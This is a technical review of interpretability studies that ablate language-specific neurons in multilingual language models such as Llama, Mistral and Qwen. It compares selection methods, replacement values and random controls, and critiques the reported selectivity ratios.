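In Llama and Mistral, accuracy on TSE fell almost to chance, although the matched control predicted text equally badly and still passed the test. Accuracy on BLiMP fell much less. Perplexity doubled when Kong and colleagues altered 2% of the neurons in these two models, or 5% in Qwen3.

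Kong and colleagues also ran eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning. In Llama, altering the Wasserstein neurons lowered the average score by about 4 percentage points, while altering the matched control lowered it by about 11. The grammar tests showed the opposite pattern, which Kong and colleagues take as evidence that these negative values serve syntax in particular. The Qwen3 results support this less well, because altering the Wasserstein neurons did slightly more damage than altering the control on the other tasks too (about 2.0 points compared with 1.7).

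A further experiment reversed the sign of the negative activations in 2% of the neurons instead of setting them to zero. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing a value moves it twice as far as zeroing it does, so some extra damage is expected, but the damage far more than doubled. The negative values therefore matter, though removing the positive values of the same neurons was more harmful than removing the negative ones.

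This study shows that small negative activations can have large effects when a model relies on them. It doesn't show that these activations help the model distinguish French from English, because all the grammar tests were in English and the study didn't select neurons by language. Nobody appears to have checked whether Wasserstein neurons overlap with the English neurons that have negative means.

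The evidence on the gate-up product z is even weaker. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the sign of z in individual neurons reflects which of 175 concepts a word belongs to. These measurements are only correlations, and they don't compare languages.

### Comparisons that are still missing

The distribution-aware method has been tested against LAPE and its variant, which both count positive activations, but not against the ranking of Kojima and colleagues. Yet the bottom 1,000 neurons in that ranking are the same kind as those with the "only the target negative" pattern. If the ranking identified most of the same English neurons, including neurons with low values would be the important step, and comparing whole histograms would add less than the results against LAPE suggest.

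The evidence comes from seven languages and from models with gated SiLU layers. Plain ReLU has no negative activations, so the two patterns with a negative target would have no direct equivalent in models that use it.

There is also no comparison with mean |z|, or with a language share based on it. In the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons selected for languages other than English are much more active in their own language than elsewhere, so the magnitude criterion would probably find many of them too. Most of the English neurons are less active on English than on other languages, so a ranking by the largest language share would assign few of them to English. These averages cover only the gate activation, so including the up branch could change either result.

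## Does switching these neurons off damage only the target language?

To test whether a model needs the neurons selected for each language, researchers switch off one language's neurons at a time and measure the damage in every language. The results form a matrix, with a row for each language whose neurons are switched off and a column for each language tested. The diagonal entries show on-target damage, and the rest show off-target damage. If each set of neurons served only its own language, every off-diagonal entry would be zero.

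Each row of the matrix shows whether one set of neurons matters mainly for its own language, and each column shows which set a language depends on most. Rows and columns can lead to different conclusions if performance drops more in some languages than in others whichever neurons are switched off. The matrix also needs a row for randomly chosen neurons, because switching off enough neurons of any kind makes a model worse.

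### The first matrices

Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE had selected and measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They used text from after September 2022 so that neither LLaMA-2 nor BLOOM had seen it in training. In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons had been zeroed. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model) showed similar patterns.

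Chinese and Japanese were an exception, because switching off either language's neurons also damaged the other. Some of this damage is expected because about a quarter of the neurons selected for the two languages belonged to both sets. Switching off French neurons raised perplexity mainly in French and Spanish when Tang and colleagues increased the share of selected neurons in steps up to 10%.

Changes in perplexity are hard to compare between columns, because perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Adding 0.1 nats to the NLL raises a perplexity of 5 by about 0.5 and a perplexity of 20 by about 2.1. A language that the model already predicts badly can therefore look more damaged than it is.

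Tang and colleagues also tested written answers. They translated a set of general questions into six languages, then had LLaMA-2 70B answer them and GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Setting the Chinese neurons to zero lowered the average grade in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46. The table shows the fall in grade for every combination of switched-off neurons and answer language, calculated from the published averages. A negative number means the grade rose.

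| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
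| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

In every column, the largest fall comes from switching off that language's own neurons. But some sets of neurons affected other languages about as much as their own. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade slightly more than the Spanish one, the Vietnamese neurons affected French and Spanish about as much as Vietnamese, and the Japanese neurons affected Chinese about as much as Japanese. Switching off random neurons changed grades by up to 0.26 in either direction, so a gap of 0.1 between two entries means little.

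The average fall is 1.39 for the target language (the diagonal) and 0.63 for other languages, a ratio of only 2.2. Switching off random neurons produces an average change of almost exactly zero, so the damage to other languages depends on which neurons are switched off. The damage is therefore less confined to the target language in written answers than in perplexity, where Tang and colleagues describe the effect on other languages as negligible. This is possibly because a model builds on its own mistakes when it writes, whereas a perplexity test gives it the correct text up to each token.

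French also seems more fragile than Japanese. It lost 0.97 points on average when another language's neurons were switched off, while Japanese lost 0.23. The table has no English row or column, so it doesn't show whether the model still answered well in English.

### The challenge from CRANE

In January 2026, *CRANE* reported that zeroing LAPE's neurons had almost no effect on LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models that Tang and colleagues had used. Because a neuron can respond to a language without being necessary for it, the paper selects neurons by their relevance, an estimate of how much each contributed to the output:

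1. Run a text through the model and treat the output score as a total amount of relevance.
2. Pass this total back through the layers, dividing it among the units according to their contributions. The sum stays the same from layer to layer.
3. Combine each neuron's relevance over the tokens, which gives one value per text.
4. For each neuron and language, compute the kurtosis of these values over many texts: the average of (R − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, where R is the relevance on one text, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation.
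5. Rescale the kurtosis within each layer, and select the neurons that exceed a threshold for the target language.

Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance is 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the other half, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. Adding the same amount to every value changes neither result. Step 5 can therefore miss a neuron that matters about equally for every Vietnamese text, even though such a neuron may well be necessary. *CRANE* uses kurtosis only to find candidates and relies on the ablation to show that they matter.

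The paper tests English with MMLU (questions on academic subjects), Chinese with C-Eval (a similar Chinese test) and Vietnamese with the Vietnamese part of Belebele (a reading test). All three are multiple-choice tests with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
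| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| Random, compared with English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, compared with Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
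| Random, compared with Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

LangSpec-F1, the paper's own score, combines two quantities:

precision = fall in the target language / (fall in the target language + largest fall in any other language)

recall = fall in the target language / original accuracy in the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A rise in accuracy counts as a fall of zero. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, Vietnamese accuracy fell from 0.3722 to 0.2233, or by 0.1489. The largest fall in another language was in English, from 0.4579 to 0.3517, or by 0.1062. This gives

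precision = 0.1489 / (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.584

recall = 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.400

LangSpec-F1 = 2 · 0.584 · 0.400 / (0.584 + 0.400) = 0.475

A high score doesn't guarantee that the damage was selective. If all three accuracies had fallen by 0.1489, precision would have been 0.5 and the score would still have been 0.44. The Vietnamese neurons scored 0.475, so harming Vietnamese more than English added only about 0.035. The random neurons compared with Chinese had a slightly higher precision, 0.60, and scored much lower only because they did less damage.

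By contrast, switching off LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy by 0.6 points and did not lower accuracy in either of the other two languages, so precision was perfect. The score was only 0.034 because the fall in Chinese accuracy was so small.

### Do CRANE's neurons meet its own standard?

According to the paper, CRANE's neurons scored higher than both LAPE's and random ones in every setting. But in the table, CRANE's neurons scored lower than random ones for Chinese (0.078 versus 0.153). Switching off CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points and Vietnamese accuracy by 3.8.

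Switching off the English neurons lowered English accuracy the most, by 11.0 points, but it also lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 28.1%. Both languages lost about 24% of their original accuracy. Since guessing gives 25%, the loss is more informative as a share of the margin above guessing. English lost about half of that margin and Vietnamese lost three-quarters, so by that measure the damage was greater in Vietnamese than in English.

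The evidence is better for the Vietnamese neurons, and the strongest evidence comes from another model. When the same neurons were switched off in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, the version trained for conversation, without being selected again, Vietnamese accuracy fell by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. Precision was 0.80 in this test. The paper gives no results for switching off random neurons in the chat model, but general damage would be unlikely to affect one language so much more than the others.

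Written answers again give a different picture. In the original model, switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered the average grade by 0.21 in Vietnamese and by 1.10 in English. The Chinese neurons, which had failed the multiple-choice test, now lowered the Chinese grade by 0.90 and the English grade by 0.66. A set can therefore look selective on one test and not on another. (The original model's grade in Vietnamese was only 1.9 out of 10, which left little room for a fall.)

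The tests also differ in task, since only Vietnamese was tested with reading comprehension. A neuron that helps the model find an answer in a passage could look specific to Vietnamese for that reason alone.

The result for LAPE is also odd, because switching off its neurons did less damage than switching off random ones in all nine combinations. One explanation is that random sets include neurons that every language uses, while LAPE favours neurons that are seldom active in most languages. This would account for the low off-target damage, but not for the low damage to the target language, which conflicts with Tang and colleagues' findings. The paper says that all methods switched off the same number of neurons, but it doesn't give the number.

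### Removing thousands of neurons at once

Armstrong and colleagues found much larger effects when they zeroed the 2% of neurons selected by language share for each domain (English, Spanish, Chinese and code). They subtracted the effect of a random set of the same size:

damage = NLL with the domain's neurons off − NLL with random neurons off

| Model | Neurons off per domain | Mean diagonal damage (nats) | Mean off-diagonal damage (nats) |
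|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 5,020 | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 4,590 | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | about 9,180 | 3.37 | 0.006 |

An increase of 1.82 nats multiplies perplexity by about 6, and an increase of 3.37 nats multiplies it by about 29. The largest single effect was in Mistral, where switching off the Chinese neurons raised the NLL of Chinese text by 8.58 nats more than switching off the random set did. The NLL of English text rose by only 0.013 nats more.

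The off-diagonal means show that switching off language-specific neurons harmed the other languages about as much as switching off random neurons, or slightly less where the mean is negative, so they don't show that the other languages were unharmed. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how much the random set raised the NLL, but they do report its effect on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems in English. Accuracy fell from 37.3% to 29.3% in Llama and from 40.7% to 34.0% in Mistral. It rose in Qwen, which they attribute to chance. Switching off 2% of a model's neurons therefore probably does some harm, whichever neurons they are. Armstrong and colleagues also used only one random set, so an unusual draw would shift every entry in a column by the same amount.

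The word problems also show off-target damage that the averages in the table don't. With the Chinese neurons off, Llama's accuracy was 19.3%, 10 percentage points (15 of the 150 questions) lower than with the random neurons off, even though the questions were in English. In Qwen and Mistral, accuracy was almost the same with either set off. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama learned more mathematics from Chinese text than the other two models did, but they infer this from the result and didn't examine the training data.

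They also conclude that larger models rely more heavily on such neurons, because the mean diagonal damage rises with model size. The evidence for this is thin, since there is only one model of each size and each comes from a different developer. Chinese also accounts for much of Mistral's mean. The other three domains average about 1.63 nats, which is lower than Qwen's mean over all four.

The damage levels off as more neurons are switched off. In Mistral, switching off the 2,293 Chinese neurons with the highest language shares, 0.5% of the model's neurons, caused 6.09 nats of damage. Four times as many neurons raised this to 8.58, and adding more made little difference. English needed more neurons than the other domains to reach its maximum damage in all three models, which suggests that English ability is spread across more neurons. The paper is inconsistent about how concentrated the damage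 is overall. Its introduction says that 2% of neurons account for about 94% of the maximum damage, but its results section gives an average of 72%.

Another weakness is that the paper describes 96 text segments per domain but doesn't mention separate segments for selecting and testing neurons. If the same text was used for both, some neurons may have been selected for the topics or style of those segments. This could inflate the diagonal, although it is unlikely to explain effects as large as 8.58 nats.

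### Chinese and English in seventeen models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested Chinese and English neurons in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by the size of the gate-up product z times its gradient, the rate at which the NLL changes with z. This product estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron without running the ablation:

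change in NLL ≈ −z · ∂NLL/∂z

The estimate is accurate for small changes, but setting many neurons to zero at once is a large change. Wu and colleagues also averaged the absolute value of the product, so a neuron whose removal would improve the prediction ranks as high as one whose removal would harm it equally. They selected the neurons using 32 sentences per language and tested them on 12 others.

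Chinese selectivity is the rise in NLL on Chinese text minus the rise on English text when the Chinese neurons are switched off. English selectivity is the reverse, with the English neurons switched off. Chinese selectivity was clearly above zero in all 17 models, ranging from 1.0 nats in Qwen3-14B to 9.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. English selectivity was clearly above zero in only five. In Llama-3.1-70B it was −4.2 nats, meaning that switching off the English neurons raised NLL more on Chinese text than on English text.

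The difference between the two languages could arise simply because Chinese is more fragile. Suppose switching off either set raises the NLL of Chinese text by 6.5 nats more than that of English text, and each set also does 2.3 nats more damage to its own language. Chinese selectivity would then be 2.3 + 6.5 = 8.8 nats and English selectivity 2.3 − 6.5 = −4.2 nats, which are the values for Llama-3.1-70B. Other combinations of causes could produce the same numbers.

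Adding the two selectivities cancels any such difference in fragility, because the difference raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum was clearly positive in all 17 models, which is better evidence of language-specific damage than either selectivity alone. Chinese was damaged relatively more by the loss of the Chinese neurons, and English by the loss of the English neurons, even in the models where English selectivity was near zero or negative.

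The results also depended on how the neurons were ranked. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues selected neurons again by how much each neuron's highest activation differed between the two languages. This measure is related to the magnitude criterion but doesn't adjust for a neuron's overall scale. Chinese selectivity was then significant in seven of the nine models, and English selectivity was also significant in seven. The equal counts suggest that the asymmetry disappeared, although Wu and colleagues call the result a reversal.

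The ranking by importance may do badly for English because, as Zhang and colleagues suggested, other languages use many of the neurons that English uses. Removing those neurons would also harm Chinese. A ranking by differences in activation leaves out neurons that behave the same way in both languages.

The study used 12 test sentences per language, which can show the direction of a large effect but not its exact size. The sentences were short and on everyday topics, so the results may not carry over to longer or more specialized text. The study's main strength is its range of models, several of which are much larger than those in the CRANE and Armstrong papers.

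### Do LAPE's neurons matter after all?

CRANE's finding that LAPE's neurons are unimportant does not hold in newer models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested accuracy on Belebele (900 questions in each of the seven languages) and MGSM (250 school maths problems in each of five). The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after mean-patching each language's neurons. The questions are the same in every language, so the columns differ only in language.

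| Model and test | LAPE: target | LAPE: others | Distribution-aware: target | Distribution-aware: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | 2.75 | 0.07 | 4.94 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 6.96 | 0.88 | 9.44 | 0.18 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Belebele | 2.46 | 0.14 | 5.56 | 0.15 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MGSM | 3.60 | 0.06 | 7.76 | −0.40 |

Switching off LAPE's neurons damaged performance in the target language and had little effect on the others. With Llama-3.1-8B on Belebele, 392 answers in the target languages changed from right to wrong and 219 from wrong to right, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. In the other languages, 409 answers changed from right to wrong and 381 from wrong to right, which is consistent with chance.

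The size of the effect varied greatly between languages. Patching LAPE's Japanese neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 23.6 points on the Japanese maths problems and by 6.2 points on the Japanese reading questions. Patching the French neurons lowered accuracy by less than one point on either test, although there were nearly as many of them.

CRANE's test was probably too insensitive to detect effects of this size. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22 points above guessing on Belebele, and switching off LAPE's neurons removed 2.75 of those points, or about an eighth. LLaMA-2 7B scored only 12.2 points above guessing in Vietnamese, so losing an eighth would have lowered its score by 1.5 points, or about 14 of the 900 questions. If its answers change in both directions as often as Llama-3.1-8B's did, the net change would typically vary by about nine questions by chance. The observed rise of ten questions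 is therefore weak evidence against a small loss.

This doesn't rule out a real difference between the models. LAPE may select less important neurons in LLaMA-2 7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, or the two papers may have selected different numbers of them. *CRANE* also used a different replacement value, zero. But there is no direct contradiction with Tang and colleagues. Their perplexity test scored the model on a million tokens per language and could detect small changes that leave most multiple-choice answers the same.

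### Hundreds of neurons or thousands

Much of the difference between LAPE's results and those of Armstrong and colleagues probably comes from the number of neurons switched off. Armstrong and colleagues' sets in Mistral-7B were 14 times as large as LAPE's average set in Llama-3.1-8B.

Both studies include results with zeroing, so they can be roughly compared. Zeroing LAPE's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the NLL of Wikipedia text in the target language by an average of 0.41 nats. Zeroing the magnitude-selected neurons in Mistral raised it by an average of 3.37 nats, about eight times as much. The magnitude-selected sets were larger, however, and did less damage per neuron on average. This per-neuron comparison favours the smaller sets, since each further neuron tends to add less damage.

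The number of neurons zeroed can't fully explain the difference in damage to Chinese. Zeroing LAPE's 715 Chinese neurons raised the NLL by 0.28 nats, while zeroing 2,293 magnitude-selected neurons raised it by 6.09, about 22 times as much with about three times as many neurons. The choice of languages may contribute. Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese, so neurons common to Chinese and Japanese could have high Chinese shares. LAPE compared both languages, so it was less likely to select those neurons. The models and test text also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the magnitude criterion is better at finding necessary neurons.

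The result for English depends most on the method used to select neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the 61 English neurons that LAPE selected lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the English reading questions and by 0.4 on the English maths problems. Patching the 188 that the distribution-aware method selected lowered it by 6.6 and 12.0 points, although this effect depends heavily on the replacement value. The small effect of patching LAPE's set is therefore not evidence that the model needs no English-specific neurons. In the 17-model study, whether English showed selectivity also depended on how the neurons were ranked.

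### What the ablations establish about necessity

Every study here switches off whole sets of neurons, so the results don't show how much each neuron matters. A few hundred neurons could account for most of the damage from switching off a set of 9,000. Switching off the first quarter of Mistral's Chinese neurons did 6.09 nats of damage, which is some evidence for this.

With that limit, there is good evidence that models need some of the selected neurons for Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, where more than one method produced large effects. For French and Spanish in current models, switching off LAPE's sets had little effect on accuracy, while switching off the distribution-aware sets lowered it by 5 to 12 points. CRANE's results support the claim that its Vietnamese set is necessary, but not that its Chinese set is, and they leave it unclear whether the English set matters more for English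 than for any other language.

Switching these neurons off rarely damages only the target language. The damage is most selective in tests of NLL and multiple-choice accuracy, where the average effect on other languages can be indistinguishable from zero or from the effect of switching off a random set of neurons. When LLaMA-2 wrote answers or Llama-3.2 solved problems step by step, switching off one language's neurons also harmed others. A small off-diagonal entry therefore means that the other languages kept the ability the test measured, though they may have lost other abilities.

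## How much do the results depend on the replacement value and the controls?

An ablation compares the normal model with one in which some neurons are set to values the researcher chooses. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists several options, including zero, the neuron's average over a set of texts (mean ablation), and its value on another, randomly chosen text (resample ablation). Mean-patching is a mean ablation that averages over texts in the other languages.

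Zero has a clear meaning as a replacement value for a feed-forward neuron, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. Setting the gate activation a to zero also makes the gate-up product z zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Zero-ablation therefore measures how well the model predicts French without the chosen neurons' contributions, while mean-patching measures how well it predicts French when those neurons behave as they do on average in other languages.

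The two replacements are almost the same for a neuron that is active on French and close to zero elsewhere, but they differ for a neuron whose normal value in French is near or below zero.

### Why zeroing the English neurons does so little

Zeroing and mean-patching differ most in English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied both to the same 188 English neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them raised the NLL of English text by 0.011 nats, while mean-patching raised it by 1.466 nats, about 130 times as much.

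Zero is close to these neurons' normal value on English text, which averages 0.05, compared with 0.69 in the other languages. Zeroing moves each neuron by about 0.5 of its own standard deviations on average, and mean-patching moves it by about 1.6.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale. They studied how models judge statements true or false, but the scale also works for two groups of languages:

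dose = (2v − a_target − a_other) / (a_target − a_other)

Here v is the replacement value, and the other two terms are the neuron's normal values in the target language and elsewhere. The dose is 1 if nothing changes, 0 halfway between the two values, and −1 if the neuron takes its value from the other languages. With the averages for the English neurons, zero has a dose of 1.16, slightly on the far side of the normal English value. Mean-patching has a dose of −1. (This is only a rough guide, because the averages combine neurons with positive and negative means.)

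The model thus predicts English almost as well without these neurons' contributions, but much worse when they take values typical of other languages. The rise of 1.466 nats shows that the neurons can disrupt English prediction, probably by adding what the model normally adds when the text is not English, but it doesn't show that the model needs their output.

### The same question for Spanish and French

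The paper describes the two interventions as giving similar results for every language except English. Its own numbers for Llama-3.1-8B don't support this for Spanish and French:

| Language | Mean activation in that language | Mean in the others | Rise in NLL, zeroed | Rise in NLL, mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
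| French | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Vietnamese | 1.08 | −0.02 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1.05 | −0.04 | 0.419 | 0.605 |

(Chinese had only 27 neurons, and neither intervention had much effect.)

For Spanish, mean-patching did eleven times as much damage as zeroing, even though its average replacement value is −0.01, which is practically zero. The distance that a typical neuron moves can't explain this difference, which more likely comes from a minority of neurons that are clearly positive in other languages, so that zero and the mean are far apart for them. About 2% of the Spanish neurons, or roughly a dozen, have a negative mean on Spanish text, and some of these may belong to that minority.

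The results for LAPE's Spanish neurons support this explanation. LAPE selects neurons that are mostly inactive outside their own languages, so its set should contain few neurons that would make zeroing and mean-patching give different results. Zeroing its 619 Spanish neurons raised the NLL by 0.066 nats, and mean-patching them raised it by 0.075. If the explanation is right, much of the damage from replacing the activations of the new method's 616 Spanish neurons comes from a small number of them. Patching those few separately would test this.

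### Which selection method looks better

The choice of replacement value also affects the comparison between the two selection methods. These are the average rises in NLL over the seven languages, again on Wikipedia text:

| Model | LAPE, zeroed | Distribution-aware, zeroed | LAPE, mean-patched | Distribution-aware, mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
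| SmolLM3-3B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.85 |

Mean-patching the distribution-aware neurons did about twice as much damage as mean-patching LAPE's neurons in two of the models, and slightly more in the third. With zeroing, the damage was nearly equal across methods in all three.

The new method still has some advantage under zeroing, because it did the same damage with fewer neurons (35% fewer in Llama-3.1-8B). The ratio of damage per neuron, calculated the same way, is about 2.4 with zeroing, compared with 4.9 with mean-patching. LAPE's average in Llama also depends heavily on Japanese, which accounts for 61% of its total. Over the other six languages, zeroing raised the NLL by an average of 0.19 nats for LAPE's neurons and 0.30 nats for the new method's.

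The paper argues that each method should be tested with the intervention that matches its definition of a language neuron. For LAPE, that means replacing activations with zero, and for the new method, with a typical value from the other languages. This is reasonable, and mean-patching doesn't put LAPE at a disadvantage in absolute terms, since patching LAPE's neurons also did more damage than zeroing them.

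A matched intervention can't show that one method is better in general. The results support the claim that the new method is better at finding neurons that disrupt a language when their activations are replaced with values from other languages. They give much weaker support to the claim that it is better at finding neurons whose contributions the model depends on.

The results also depend on which number the researcher replaces. Selecting neurons by z and patching z instead of a lowered the new method's selectivity in Llama-3.1-8B from 193.9 to 97.2. The means of z differ between languages about a quarter as much as the means of a, so patching z changes the neurons' values less. Since z is positive about half the time, its mean is probably often close to zero, which would make mean-patching z similar to zero-ablation.

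Effects of this size also occur outside language neurons. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a small set of components and replaced the rest. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement value was zero and in 3% when the values were resampled. According to the paper, zeroing also removes components that work against the prediction, which makes the remaining set look more capable than it is.

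By contrast, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference between replacing weights with zero and with their overall mean, because the mean was close to zero. Testing a second replacement value is therefore informative only if it differs enough from the first. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* used zero in one experiment and a different language's mean in the other, so its two effect sizes are not directly comparable.

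### Does mean-patching create the effect it measures?

Selecting neurons whose values differ greatly between languages and then moving them across that difference risks circularity. For a small change, the damage is roughly the distance moved times the model's sensitivity to the neuron. Selecting them this way makes the distance large, so the damage could be large even if the model is no more sensitive to these neurons than to others.

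To test this, the distribution-aware paper moved random neurons equally far:

1. For each language, measure how far mean-patching moves the selected neurons, in standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B the average was between 1.6 and 2.2.
2. Draw random neurons that neither method had selected, with the same number in each layer.
3. Shift them away from their averages in the target language by the same number of standard deviations.
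4. Measure the rise in NLL, and repeat with three random draws.

The random neurons raised the NLL in the target language by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected ones. The random neurons raised it equally in the other languages, while the selected neurons raised it there by only 0.006. In SmolLM3-3B, the random neurons raised the NLL in the target language by 0.010 and the selected ones by 1.395.

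A large displacement alone therefore doesn't produce the effect. The control only matches displacement in standard deviations, though, so if the random neurons normally vary less than the selected ones, they also moved less in absolute terms. The paper doesn't report the raw distances.

In the paper's half-distance test, moving the random neurons half as far caused about half the damage, 0.006 nats. To do as much damage as the selected neurons, the random ones would have needed to move about 90 times as far if damage keeps growing in proportion to distance, or about ten times as far if it grows with the square of the distance. A difference in raw distance could explain part of the gap in damage, but probably not most of it.

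Mean-patching also moves hundreds of neurons together into a pattern that normally occurs when the model processes other languages, whereas the random shifts form no such pattern and may partly cancel out. Moving the selected neurons equally far in the opposite direction, away from the other languages, could separate the effect of the distance moved from the effect of the pattern.

The control also doesn't settle the comparison with LAPE. Outside English, LAPE's neurons are only about half as active in their own language as the new method's. Mean-patching therefore probably changes their activations less, which may explain some of the new method's advantage. An experiment that changed both sets' activations by the same amount would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

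### What makes a fair baseline?

The simplest control is to switch off a random set of neurons of the same size. In *CRANE*'s test of written answers, switching off the English neurons lowered LLaMA-2 7B's average grade in English from 3.23 to 1.64, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 2.10. About 70% of the fall from switching off the English neurons could therefore be general damage.

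Random sets differ, so a control needs more than one. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used five. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* compared targeted and random ablations on 100 texts with a paired test, which accounts for differences between the texts but not for the chance of drawing an unusual random set.

A random control set of the same size may not be a fair comparison if its neurons are in different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 66% of the single-language neurons chosen by the new method are in the last five layers, compared with about 16% of a random set drawn evenly from the whole model. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* reports that some models can use later layers to recover from changes in early ones, so changing an evenly drawn set may do too little damage to be a fair baseline for neurons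 near the end.

Armstrong and colleagues' random baseline has this weakness, because they drew its neurons evenly across layers, while their Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers. However, their results provide a partial check. Switching off Mistral's Chinese neurons severely damaged Chinese but affected English hardly more than switching off random neurons did. If the damage came only from the neurons' position, English should have suffered too, unless it is much less sensitive to changes in those layers.

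Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% most active neurons from both the selected set and the random set. This probably affects the random baseline more, since few of these neurons have a high enough language share to be selected anyway. In Mistral, the exclusion covers 459 neurons, and a random set of 2% would otherwise contain about nine of them. Removing even a few very influential neurons could do a lot of general damage, so the exclusion may reduce the baseline damage and thereby increase the net damage.

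Selecting and testing neurons on the same text can also inflate the measured damage. The distribution-aware paper selected neurons on one Wikipedia collection and tested them on another and on FLORES. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average on-target damage was 1.20 nats on the Wikipedia text and 1.69 on FLORES, so the neurons' effect is not limited to encyclopedia articles.

### Ratios near zero and scores per neuron

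Armstrong and colleagues report ratios of on-target to off-target damage of up to 595 to 1. The highest ratio evidently comes from Mistral, where on-target damage averaged 3.37 nats and off-target damage about 0.006 nats. The ratio would have been about 215 if the off-target average had been 0.01 nats higher, and negative if it had been 0.01 nats lower. A different random set could easily change the average by that much, because the damage from the random set is subtracted from every entry.

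The lowest reported ratio, 37 to 1, is even harder to interpret. It matches the ratio of Llama's averages, 2.19 and −0.060 nats, with the minus sign dropped. Slightly more harm to the other languages would have brought the second average closer to zero and made the ratio look better.

The distribution-aware paper avoids negative values in its main results but still divides by very small numbers. For the same 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text, it gives a selectivity of 274 in one place and 198 in another. It doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how it averaged over languages. With on-target damage of 1.198 nats, a change of less than 0.002 nats in the off-target average would account for the difference. Reporting the two kinds of damage separately, with their uncertainty, would be more informative than reporting their ratio.

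Damage per neuron favours small sets, because total damage levels off as a set grows. For Mistral's Chinese neurons, damage per neuron was 0.0027 nats for the top 2,293 but only 0.0004 for the top 22,938, although the larger set includes the smaller one. The measure is fair only for comparing sets of similar size.

### What a group ablation leaves unknown

Removing a group of neurons also doesn't show what each one does. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone may cause no damage, while removing both causes a lot. Dividing the joint damage by two then gives each neuron a higher score than it would get if it were removed alone.

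The standard way to measure such an interaction is to subtract the separate effects from the joint effect. The new method's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B can be divided into those that LAPE also selected and the rest. Patching both groups together did 1.20 nats of damage. The interaction was 0.64 nats, so more than half of the damage appeared only when both groups were patched.

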